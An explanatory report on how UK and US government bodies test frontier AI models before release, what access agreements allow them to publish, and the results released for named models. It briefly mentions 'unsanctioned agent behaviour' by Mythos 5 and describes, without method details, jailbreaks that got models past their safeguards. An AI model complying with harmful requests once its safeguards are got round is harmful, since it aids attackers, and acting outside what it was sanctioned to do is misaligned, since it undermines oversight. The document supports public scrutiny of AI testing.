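# Government disclosure of pre-release tests on named AI models

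## Who tests AI models before release and what a test produces

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model before its developer releases it to the public or to customers. Developers test their own models, and since about the start of 2024 several have also let government specialists in the United Kingdom and the United States test them under voluntary agreements. The models tested are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. They can write software, answer technical questions in most sciences and, with the right tools, work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

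A government that waits for the release learns what a model can do at the same time as everyone else, including criminals. With a few weeks' notice, it can warn the operators of hospitals or power grids, and the developer has time to fix weak safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute gave further reasons in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its detailed October 2024 account of how such tests run. Outside testers have no stake in the product and can check a company's claims about it, and state testers can draw on what the government knows about national security threats.

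A government test of an AI model can end without any publication, and it does not lead to a binding standard. By comparison, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in the United States crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### The three bodies and their powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body. Ministers presented its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, to Parliament in November 2023, and the institute took its current name in February 2025. AISI tests models before and after release, advises ministers and developers, and publishes some of its findings. It cannot approve or block a model. In October 2024, it said the science was not mature enough for certification, meaning a confident assurance that a particular system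 is safe. The next month, it wrote that the companies are "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models".

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden. Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary under President Donald Trump, renamed it in June 2025. The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out its remit. CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". By October 2026 the centre had a third name, given on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page,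 and almost the same remit. The agreements and assessments of the preceding year carry the name CAISI. Like AISI, the centre measures and advises, and it has no power to approve a release.

CAISI is small for the job. In November 2026 ABC News reported that it was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Who directs its staff has also become less clear. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an account by the news website The Information of a plan for three senior officials to report to the White House science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The latter's White House office, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), took a leading part in model testing during 2026. Some critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings,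 while others expect the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

The third body is the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Its role comes from Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave several departments 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are above a threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, the organisations that can use it before general release. Under Section 3, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

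WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, noted that an intelligence agency therefore makes the designation instead of a civilian standards body, and predicted that the process would be classified. Consistent with that prediction, the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

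The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to their models before release. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill is still a proposal, and US testing remains voluntary.

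### One test from start to finish

A developer close to launch leaves testers little time, so AISI designs its experiments before the model arrives and has reviewers approve them, along with a draft of the report. Staff use separate code names for the company and the exercise, and only people on a named list see the material. These details come from the 2024 post and may have changed since.

The developer then supplies the model, often in more than one form. The version that customers will use is trained to refuse some requests, and separate filters may block what gets past the refusals. A reduced-safeguard version has some or all of these safeguards removed. Testers want it because they can learn very little about a model's capability from a refusal. A model that refuses to explain how to make a toxic compound may or may not be capable of explaining it, and the risk is very different in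 the two cases. Users may also find a way around the safeguards later.

The AI Security Institute asked in 2024 for versions of models with and without safeguards, and for the ability to switch filters on and off and train the models further. NIST wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) described the aim as understanding the models' "unmitigated capabilities". CAISI's agreements with the developers also allow testing in classified settings, which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations in its written remit.

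For cyber, AISI makes heavy use of capture-the-flag exercises. Testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system, give the model software tools and a way to act on the results, and count the run as a success if the model finds the flag. Tests of autonomy use a similar set-up to see how far a model gets through a long chain of steps on its own. In biology and chemistry, testers can ask the model expert questions and have a second model grade the answers against a rubric written by specialists. They can also run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search. To test safeguards, testers try to get past the model's refusals and filters.

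A test can produce a finding about a model's safeguards as well as a score for its knowledge. One example is DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI built with CAISI. It has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, with the best at roughly 67%. Its research lead was more surprised that models mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use.

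How long all this takes depends on how deep the testers go. AISI's 2024 plan had three tiers:

| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Some manual work, new attack strategies, limited expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing, possibly an uplift study | Several weeks |

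A worrying result at one tier leads to testing at the next. AISI called the tiers a work in progress, and they are not a US rule. If US testing followed them, the first two tiers could fit comfortably within the 30 days in Trump's order, but the third could fit only if it started early.

AISI aims to give the developer its results before launch. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) explained that findings also reach national security partners within government. In the United States, specialists from several agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The developer may not see everything. AISI wants guarantees that companies will not log its test questions, and in 2024 it was still working out how to tell developers about national security findings.

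After that the decision belongs to the developer. It may strengthen a filter or retrain the model, or release it unchanged.

### The six items of disclosure

A finished test leaves a government with six different things that it could make public.

1. That a test took place. In its May 2026 announcement NIST counted more than 40 completed CAISI evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased, and did not name the models.
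2. Which model and version the testers had. The AI Security Institute lists a post of November 2024 on Anthropic's "upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet", where the word "upgraded" separates the model from an earlier one of the same name.
3. The terms of access, such as when testers got the model, in what form and for how long. In August 2024, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agency disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide major new models both before and after release.
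4. The method. AISI has published Inspect, the software in which it writes its tests, but does not want to reveal its full methodology even to the developers.
5. The results. By October 2024 AISI had reported results for four language models, which it described in its post of that month only as coming "from major companies".
6. What the developer or the government did about the results. In the 2025 factsheet the AI Security Institute gave this in general terms: its findings help companies strengthen safeguards in areas such as cyber tasks.

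A government can release any one of these and withhold most of the others. NIST's count of 40 evaluations discloses the first item and, with the remark about reduced safeguards, a little of the third. The title of AISI's Claude post alone discloses the first two. A single item can also be released in part. Scale described DualChem's subject matter and overall scores but kept the questions private, because a model that has seen a test before can score well on it without having the skill. The labels "published" and "secret" fit such cases poorly, since the public may know that a test happened but have no way to learn how the model did, or may see scores for models it cannot identify.

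Some items are also of little use without others. The meaning of a score depends on whether the testers had the model's filters on or off, so a government that publishes the score without that information may mislead people even if everything it publishes is true.

### Why a result is a snapshot

AISI calls an independent evaluation a "snapshot". In a hypothetical example, testers give a model ten tasks that involve breaking into a computer. With its filters on, the model refuses and completes none. With the filters off, in a plain chat window, it completes two. When the testers add a command line and software that lets it retry after errors, it completes seven. All three results would be correct for the same model, and a headline could use any of them.

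The model can also change after it is tested. Developers often keep adjusting a model until launch, and AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions close to the one customers will get. AISI regarded how close a proxy must be as an open scientific question. After launch, a developer may connect the model to web search or let customers train it further, and outsiders may find new ways to draw out its abilities or get around its safeguards. AISI gave such developments as reasons to test again.

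Tests can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. Testers overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses separate tasks for each. Underestimates are harder to rule out. AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get the most out of a model that a determined user might. It had also found that performance varies greatly between different kinds of cyber task, so a poor score on one kind is weak evidence about the others. A success under sound conditions is therefore stronger evidence than a failure, because it shows that the model can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not find a way to make the model do it in the days they had.

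## Access agreements and what they let a government say

Neither AISI nor CAISI can compel a developer to hand over a model. Both rely on access agreements, the contracts or memoranda under which a developer lets a government test a model. These agreements can also limit what the government says afterwards. Even if an agreement allows publication, a developer that dislikes the result can decline to supply its next model.

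### From a promise to contracts

The British arrangement began in June 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said at London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", according to Tech Monitor's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. The commitment, as he described it, covered access but left open whether test results could be published. That November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments and leading companies backed state testing of new models before and after release. This was a political pledge, with no legal penalty for companies that ignored it.

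In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, signed separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It planned to collaborate closely with the British institute in giving both companies feedback on their models. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the earlier two. The Commerce Department later removed the announcement from its website.

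Trump's executive order followed in June. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, distinguished access by governments from access by independent evaluators and by the security researchers who defend networks. It argued that the order strengthened a state's claim to see and assess a model before anyone else. In 2024 the two governments had planned to work together, but if one claims first access, the other has to wait.

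### What outsiders know about the terms

Few of the agreements are public. The UK government has put its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on its website. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to a parliamentary question about measurable deliverables, the minister Kanishka Narayan said the government had signed them "to support industry cooperation" and referred the questioner to the texts. It is unclear whether any of the three is the contract under which AISI tests models. NIST announced the American agreements in press releases that did not include the texts. In September, organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to release its testing framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

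What outsiders know about the terms therefore comes mostly from official remarks and from what the testers have gone on to publish.

The access agreements probably protect both the developer's secrets and the government's. The AI Security Institute has said that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it "non-public tooling and safeguard details", some of which a company could regard as trade secrets. National security evaluations, in turn, require what the UK government called "very sensitive knowledge". What a government can publish depends largely on how the contract defines confidential information. The government can publish its testers' scores if the definition covers only material that the developer has marked as secret, but it needs the developer's consent for every figure if the definition covers everything the testers learn through their access. Neither government has made clear which definition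 it accepted.

A contract may also let the developer review a report before publication. The developer would typically receive a draft and have a fixed number of days to comment and request changes. If the developer could only correct errors and remove secrets, the government would still control the conclusions, but a right of approval would let the developer block publication of a bad result. Companies see at least some of AISI's findings before the public does, but it is unknown whether they can remove anything.

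In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because of what it might do to computer networks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI released its findings six days later. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that AISI later published a post on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" with Mythos 5. AISI can therefore name a model and report findings that its developer would probably not want publicised. Outsiders cannot tell whether AISI had a contractual right to publish or whether Anthropic agreed each time, and the difference would matter if a company objected.

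Ownership of the results is separate from confidentiality. A government may own the report its staff write and still be unable to publish the parts that contain a company's secrets. If the developer owned the results, it could use the favourable ones in its marketing and decide what happened to the rest. It is not publicly known who owns the results in either country.

CAISI's agreements provide for classified testing. Results from a classified setting are subject to the government's secrecy rules as well as the contract. The developer's consent would not be enough to publish them, and some of the developer's staff might lack the clearance to read them.

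### Why a publication rule can cost access

A simple model of the developer's decision shows why a government might accept restrictive terms. Let *V* be the value of the test to the developer, which gets free work from specialists and some credibility with customers. Let *p* be the chance that the test leads to a damaging publication, and *C* the cost to the developer if it does. A developer that cares only about money grants access when

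*V* > *p* × *C*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the test is worth £2 million to the developer and a damaging publication would cost it £10 million. The developer grants access if it thinks the chance of such a publication is below 20%. A mild rule has the government publish a summary that the developer has reviewed, while a strict rule has the government publish every result.

| Rule | Chance of a damaging publication | Expected cost | Value of the test | Developer's choice |
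|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | £1 million | £2 million | Grants access |
| Strict | 30% | £3 million | £2 million | Refuses |

Under the strict rule, the government publishes nothing in this case and also doesn't learn what it would have learned privately under the mild rule.

The loss is worse than it looks because developers with worse-behaved models are more likely to refuse. Suppose a second model is better behaved, and its developer sees only a 5% chance of a damaging result even under the strict rule. The expected cost is £500,000, and the developer agrees. The government tests the safer model, publishes a reassuring report, and never sees the other one. Readers of its reports would conclude that frontier models are safer than they are.

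A legal duty to submit models changes the developer's calculation. Under the strict rule, the developer of the first model expects to lose £1 million by granting access, because the expected cost is £3 million and the value is £2 million. If refusing brings a certain fine of £5 million, it will submit the model. Any penalty above £1 million would be enough if the developer expected to pay it. If a regulator enforced the £5 million fine in only one case in ten, the expected penalty would be £500,000 and the developer would still refuse. A government with a well-enforced duty can choose its publication rule on other grounds, such as security, because it no longer has to offer silence in exchange for access. The proposed American AI Security Act would create such a duty in the United States.

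A legal duty to provide access could still leave testers without what they need. They need more than the model itself, and the non-public tooling and safeguard details that Anthropic and OpenAI supplied are hard to specify in a statute. A reluctant company could hand over exactly what the law required and answer no questions about it. The tests would then be shallower and more likely to miss what the model can do.

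Publicity can partly substitute for a fine. If a government names the models it asked for but did not get, customers may suspect that a developer has something to hide. If that suspicion costs the developer £1.5 million, granting access is cheaper than refusing, even under the strict rule. This works only if customers notice the disclosure and the developer itself chose to refuse.

Another government may partly decide whether a tester gets access. Suppose that giving the model to a foreign tester too early would cost the developer £4 million in damaged relations with its home government. Under the mild rule, the developer would now lose £3 million by granting access. It would still lose £2 million if the tester promised to publish nothing, so no concession on publication could get the tester access. AISI may have been in roughly this position in September 2026.

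### The models that AISI did not get

AISI had benefited from voluntary access until then. The Star reported that in April it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos. A warning came in June, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department lifted the ban within three weeks, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the administration's approach as volatile. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI was able to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted it to selected American organisations.

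Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. Its announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American bodies had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the newspaper's claim that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before release. It added that Anthropic had given the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Anthropic did not give AISI a reason for the decision, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV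 Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

In Parliament on 9 September, Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the withheld model. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and could also help to keep the country safer. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported the exchange and a Cabinet Office statement that neither confirmed nor denied the report about Mythos 5.1. The statement instead mentioned OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested the previous week, before its public release.

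The Commons Business and Trade Committee was meanwhile having trouble getting a meeting with AISI. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to complain that a July request had not been confirmed until that week (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI then offered a date in the conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne wanted an answer by 15 September.

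De Zoete also wrote to Byrne that month, saying Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quoted that passage, in which he also said that AISI spoke to Anthropic daily and had long-standing arrangements to test models from the major developers. He cited the test of GPT-6 Astra as evidence that early access continued. Mint quoted a further passage, in which he said that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

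This careful wording refers to a range of models, which is fewer than all of them, and leaves open whether AISI regarded Mythos 5.1, an update to a model it had already tested, as a jump it needed to see. His account of Anthropic's position matches what the company had already announced. The letter was useful mainly because a named official accepted that AISI had not had access to the model.

A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A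 British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. In its own statement, the British government said that AISI "continues to work closely with the US government" and did not address the request.

It is unclear whether the request was new. The American official described it as settled practice ("this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out"), while Bloomberg called it a change of policy. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra could fit either account, since the US government may have tested that model first and then let OpenAI share it, though this is not established. The request's link to Mythos 5.1 is also an inference. Politico wrote that Anthropic "appears" to have complied, and Anthropic declined to comment.

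It is also unclear how many models the request kept from AISI. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. ITPro reported that AISI would not get early access to the new models, but neither company had confirmed this when the article was published. After a general release, AISI can use the version customers get, but it still needs the developer's help to get a version with reduced safeguards. It can also no longer report a problem before the public is exposed to it.

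### Who told the public

Most of what the public learned about access in September came from companies and journalists. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 was for American organisations, and the Financial Times reported that this had shut out AISI. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico revealed the ONCD request, citing two anonymous sources. The British official who confirmed the request to Bloomberg was also anonymous. De Zoete appears to have been the first official to acknowledge under his own name that AISI lacked the model, in a letter to a parliamentary committee after the Financial Times had reported it.

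Ministers were less forthcoming. On 23 September, the day before Politico's report, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne about the government's approach to AI regulation and did not mention access to models. He was answering a letter on regulation in general, so the omission is only weak evidence that he was hiding anything. But it meant that a committee examining AI security learned of the American request from the press a day later, unless it already knew.

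Diplomacy is a more likely reason for the silence than confidentiality clauses. Burnham met Trump in New York on 22 September and was promoting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI, and a public complaint about American policy would have undermined that effort. The agreements seem to have let officials disclose at least whether a test had taken place, since British officials readily named GPT-6 Astra as a model AISI had tested, and de Zoete named Mythos 5.1 as one it lacked.

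### What has happened since

The British government announced on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) credited work with "leading AI developers and the US Government". In a speech that day Narayan, by then the AI minister and attending cabinet, named one of the models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said ministers had spent recent weeks working to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, including at the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* said the Telegraph had reported that the White House changed course after Narayan lobbied it.

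The word "retain" conflicts with newspaper reports that Britain had lost access and won it back, but it is consistent with the government's earlier statements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* pointed out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The announcement did not list all the models under evaluation, and it left unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. It also left unclear whether Washington had dropped its claim to test first or had only cleared this group of models. If the claim stands, the same delay could happen with the next model.

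Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation.

Byrne's committee, by then the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reached a firmer conclusion in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to new models before release, and listed the lack of statutory powers over access among ten gaps in British law. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent checks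 of safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's deployment.

Such a law would give developers more reason to cooperate with AISI, as the fine does in the bargaining example. It would be harder to apply to a case like that of September 2026. The committee acknowledged that most of the advanced models are developed by companies based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Britain's main sanction would probably be to keep a model off the British market, which would matter little to a developer offering it only to American organisations. And if Washington had told the company to wait, the company would have to choose which government to disobey.

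## What the United Kingdom has published about named models

AISI has published pages of scores for some of the models it has tested, and for others only the fact that it tested them. Its first results, in 2024, referred to models by code names, but it has since used their real names. It has disclosed much more about how models performed than about the terms on which it got access to them or what developers did with its findings.

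### Five models under colour names

AISI (2024) published its first test results on 20 May 2024 in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* described AISI as the first government-backed organisation to publish such results. AISI had tested five language models in April, all already in public use, and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It identified the developers only as "major labs" and gave no reason for the code names. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders also didn't know whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

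AISI described its methods in detail. To test cyber skills, it used 83 public capture-the-flag problems written for high-school students, 12 for university students, and 10 private ones written by experts. Each model had three attempts at each problem. The best models solved more than half of the high-school problems but struggled with the university ones. In chemistry and biology, AISI asked more than 600 private questions and compared the models' answers with those of human specialists, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most models did about as well as the specialists. Purple and Blue completed 20% to 40% of the short computer tasks, which would take a software engineer less than an hour, but none of the long ones.

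Three days earlier the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had criticised this kind of testing. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* summarised its complaint that developers can train a model on the test questions or be selective about which tests they use. AISI's private problems partly address the first point, because no model could have been trained on them and the models did about as well on them as on the public ones.

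The safeguard results were worse. AISI tested four of the five models through the standard interface that developers offer to customers, with the models' normal protections in place. When AISI asked its private harmful questions without any attack, Green answered up to 28% of them. When AISI added basic attacks, every model answered almost every question at least once in five attempts. AISI sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model, but Green's customers had no way to know that they were using it.

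The colours let readers connect one model's results across subjects. Green was the weakest of the three models AISI tested on the computer tasks and the most likely to answer harmful questions. In science, it did slightly worse than the specialists. But readers can't connect any colour to a model in a later report, so they can't tell whether Green's successor was safer. The number of models is also slightly uncertain. AISI counted four in October 2024, perhaps because it left out Yellow, which has no safeguard results.

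AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published on the same day as the post that gave models colour names, confirmed that AISI had tested one frontier model before its release. The Chancellor had mentioned this test in that year's Budget. AISI did not name the model or give results, but promised to share more "in due course". Its first report on a pre-release test came six months later and covered a newer model.

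### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024 and mentioned the government test in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. UK AISI and US AISI published their joint results on 19 November, 28 days after the release. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* is a summary for general readers. A long technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes the tasks and the software that the testers built around the model.

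The institutes ran separate tests in four areas: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared the model with its predecessor of June 2024 and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. A month later they used many of the same tests on OpenAI's o1, which makes it possible to set the scores side by side:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
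|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK cyber, "non-expert" tasks | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK cyber, "apprentice" tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US cyber, 40 public tasks | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |
| US machine-learning tasks | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |

In the cyber rows, a model gets credit for a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A "non-expert" is someone like a software engineer with little or no security training, and an "apprentice" has worked in security for one to three years. The machine-learning row measures how much the model improved another model, with 100% being the largest improvement humans have achieved.

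Some of the gaps between models amount to a single task. AISI had 14 apprentice tasks in November, so 36% is five tasks and 29% is four. On the 40 American tasks, 32.5% is 13 tasks and 35% is 14. Sonnet was one task ahead in the British test and one behind in the American test, differences too small to rank it against its rivals.

The safeguard tests produced clearer results. AISI took an attack it had developed against the older Sonnet and used it unchanged on the new one. The new model answered 78% of a public set of harmful questions on the first attempt, and 98% within five attempts. The figures were 72% and 85% on part of a private set of questions about crime, which AISI wrote with advice from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. In a third test, where the model could use software tools, a simple attack raised the share of harmful tasks it complied with from 13% to 84%. AISI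 judged that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes referred to the attacks by number and left out the details that would show readers how to defeat the safeguards.

AISI withheld its results on biology, writing only that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The American institute published biology results from a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory research. The model alone did worse than human experts in most categories, but with specialist software it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Because the questions were public, these results are a poor guide to what AISI may have found with its own.

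The institutes warned against reading the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release, and they acknowledged several limits of the tests. They had tuned their software mainly to the two Claude models, which may have put OpenAI's at a disadvantage. They had spent much less on each task than a human worker would cost, and a user with more time and money might get more out of the model. They had tested a pre-release version, and a later version could give different results.

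The institutes were less open about access. They mentioned "a limited period" before release but did not give its length. The safeguard tests had to run with safeguards on, but the institutes did not state in their summary whether they had a version with reduced safeguards for the other tests. That could matter for the cyber tests, where a refusal counts as a failure. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release, but the summary does not cover what Anthropic did with them.

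### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* 13 days later, on 18 December, a shorter gap than for the earlier report. It covered three areas this time and included no safeguard tests. AISI again did not publish its biology results.

In the accompanying technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) disclosed that their copy of o1 lacked some of the protections planned for the public version, but did not specify which. Their copy also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers adjusted their software to help the model recover from errors, and warned that a better-tuned version might score higher. AISI wrote that it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities in the time it had.

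On most tests o1 did about as well as the comparison models. The exception was the American cyber test, where o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks and the best comparison model solved 14. It solved three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. Staff from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American networks, reviewed records of the runs.

The technical report gives two different figures for o1's success rate on the apprentice cyber tasks, which looks like a mistake. The rate is 46% in the overview, level with the upgraded Sonnet, but 36% in the detailed results, ten points behind. NIST's web summary gives the lower figure, even after an update in February 2025. AISI used 13 apprentice tasks. If each one counts as either solved or unsolved, 36% is impossible, because five successes would be 38% and six would be 46%. AISI considered o1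 to be within the margin of error of the best models on most cyber skills, so the discrepancy hardly affects its conclusion, but people are likely to quote the figure.

Sonnet's own score also rose, from 36% of the apprentice tasks in November to 46% in December, with no new release in between. These figures would fit five successes out of 14 tasks and six out of 13, so one more success and one fewer task could account for the ten-point increase.

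### Pooled results in 2025

The joint series stopped there. No title or summary on the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) list of blog posts names a tested model again until 26 November 2025, more than 11 months later. That day AISI described its alignment evaluations, which check for signs that a model will act against its users' intentions. They covered an early copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, tested before the model's release, and two other Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1.

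AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations. AISI intended it to give governments, industry and the public a shared picture of where AI was heading, but the headline findings don't name the models. The summary refers to "the first model" to reach expert level without identifying it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also leaves out the names when it reports how long AISI's testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of model, an improvement of roughly 40 times.

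A minister can use that finding to judge whether safeguards are improving without knowing the names, but it is much less useful to anyone choosing a product. The government also announced that every system tested remained vulnerable and that protection "still varies across companies". AISI presumably knew which companies did better, and a hospital or bank would want that information.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

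AISI resumed naming models prominently in April 2026, when it published its results on Claude Mythos Preview. The results came out six days after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, before most people could use it.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks 73% of the time. No model had completed any such task before April 2025. AISI also tested it on two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a long attack in full. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a company's network and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours.

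Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is probably a better measure of the difference between the two models, because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

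AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Results were still improving when the model hit the cap, so a better-funded attacker might do better. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to their networks, but AISI could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model did not complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial controls.

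In the post, AISI did not state when it received the model or whether Anthropic's filters were on. The model attacked when AISI told it to, so any safeguards it had did not stop it in this setting. After presenting the results, AISI advised organisations to take steps such as installing security updates promptly and keeping proper logs. It did not report any changes by Anthropic.

AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 around the end of that month. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a set of 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models AISI had tested, and the second to complete one of the ranges from start to finish. The arrival of a second model from a different company mattered more than its exact score, because withholding Mythos Preview from the public would not keep the capability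 rare for long.

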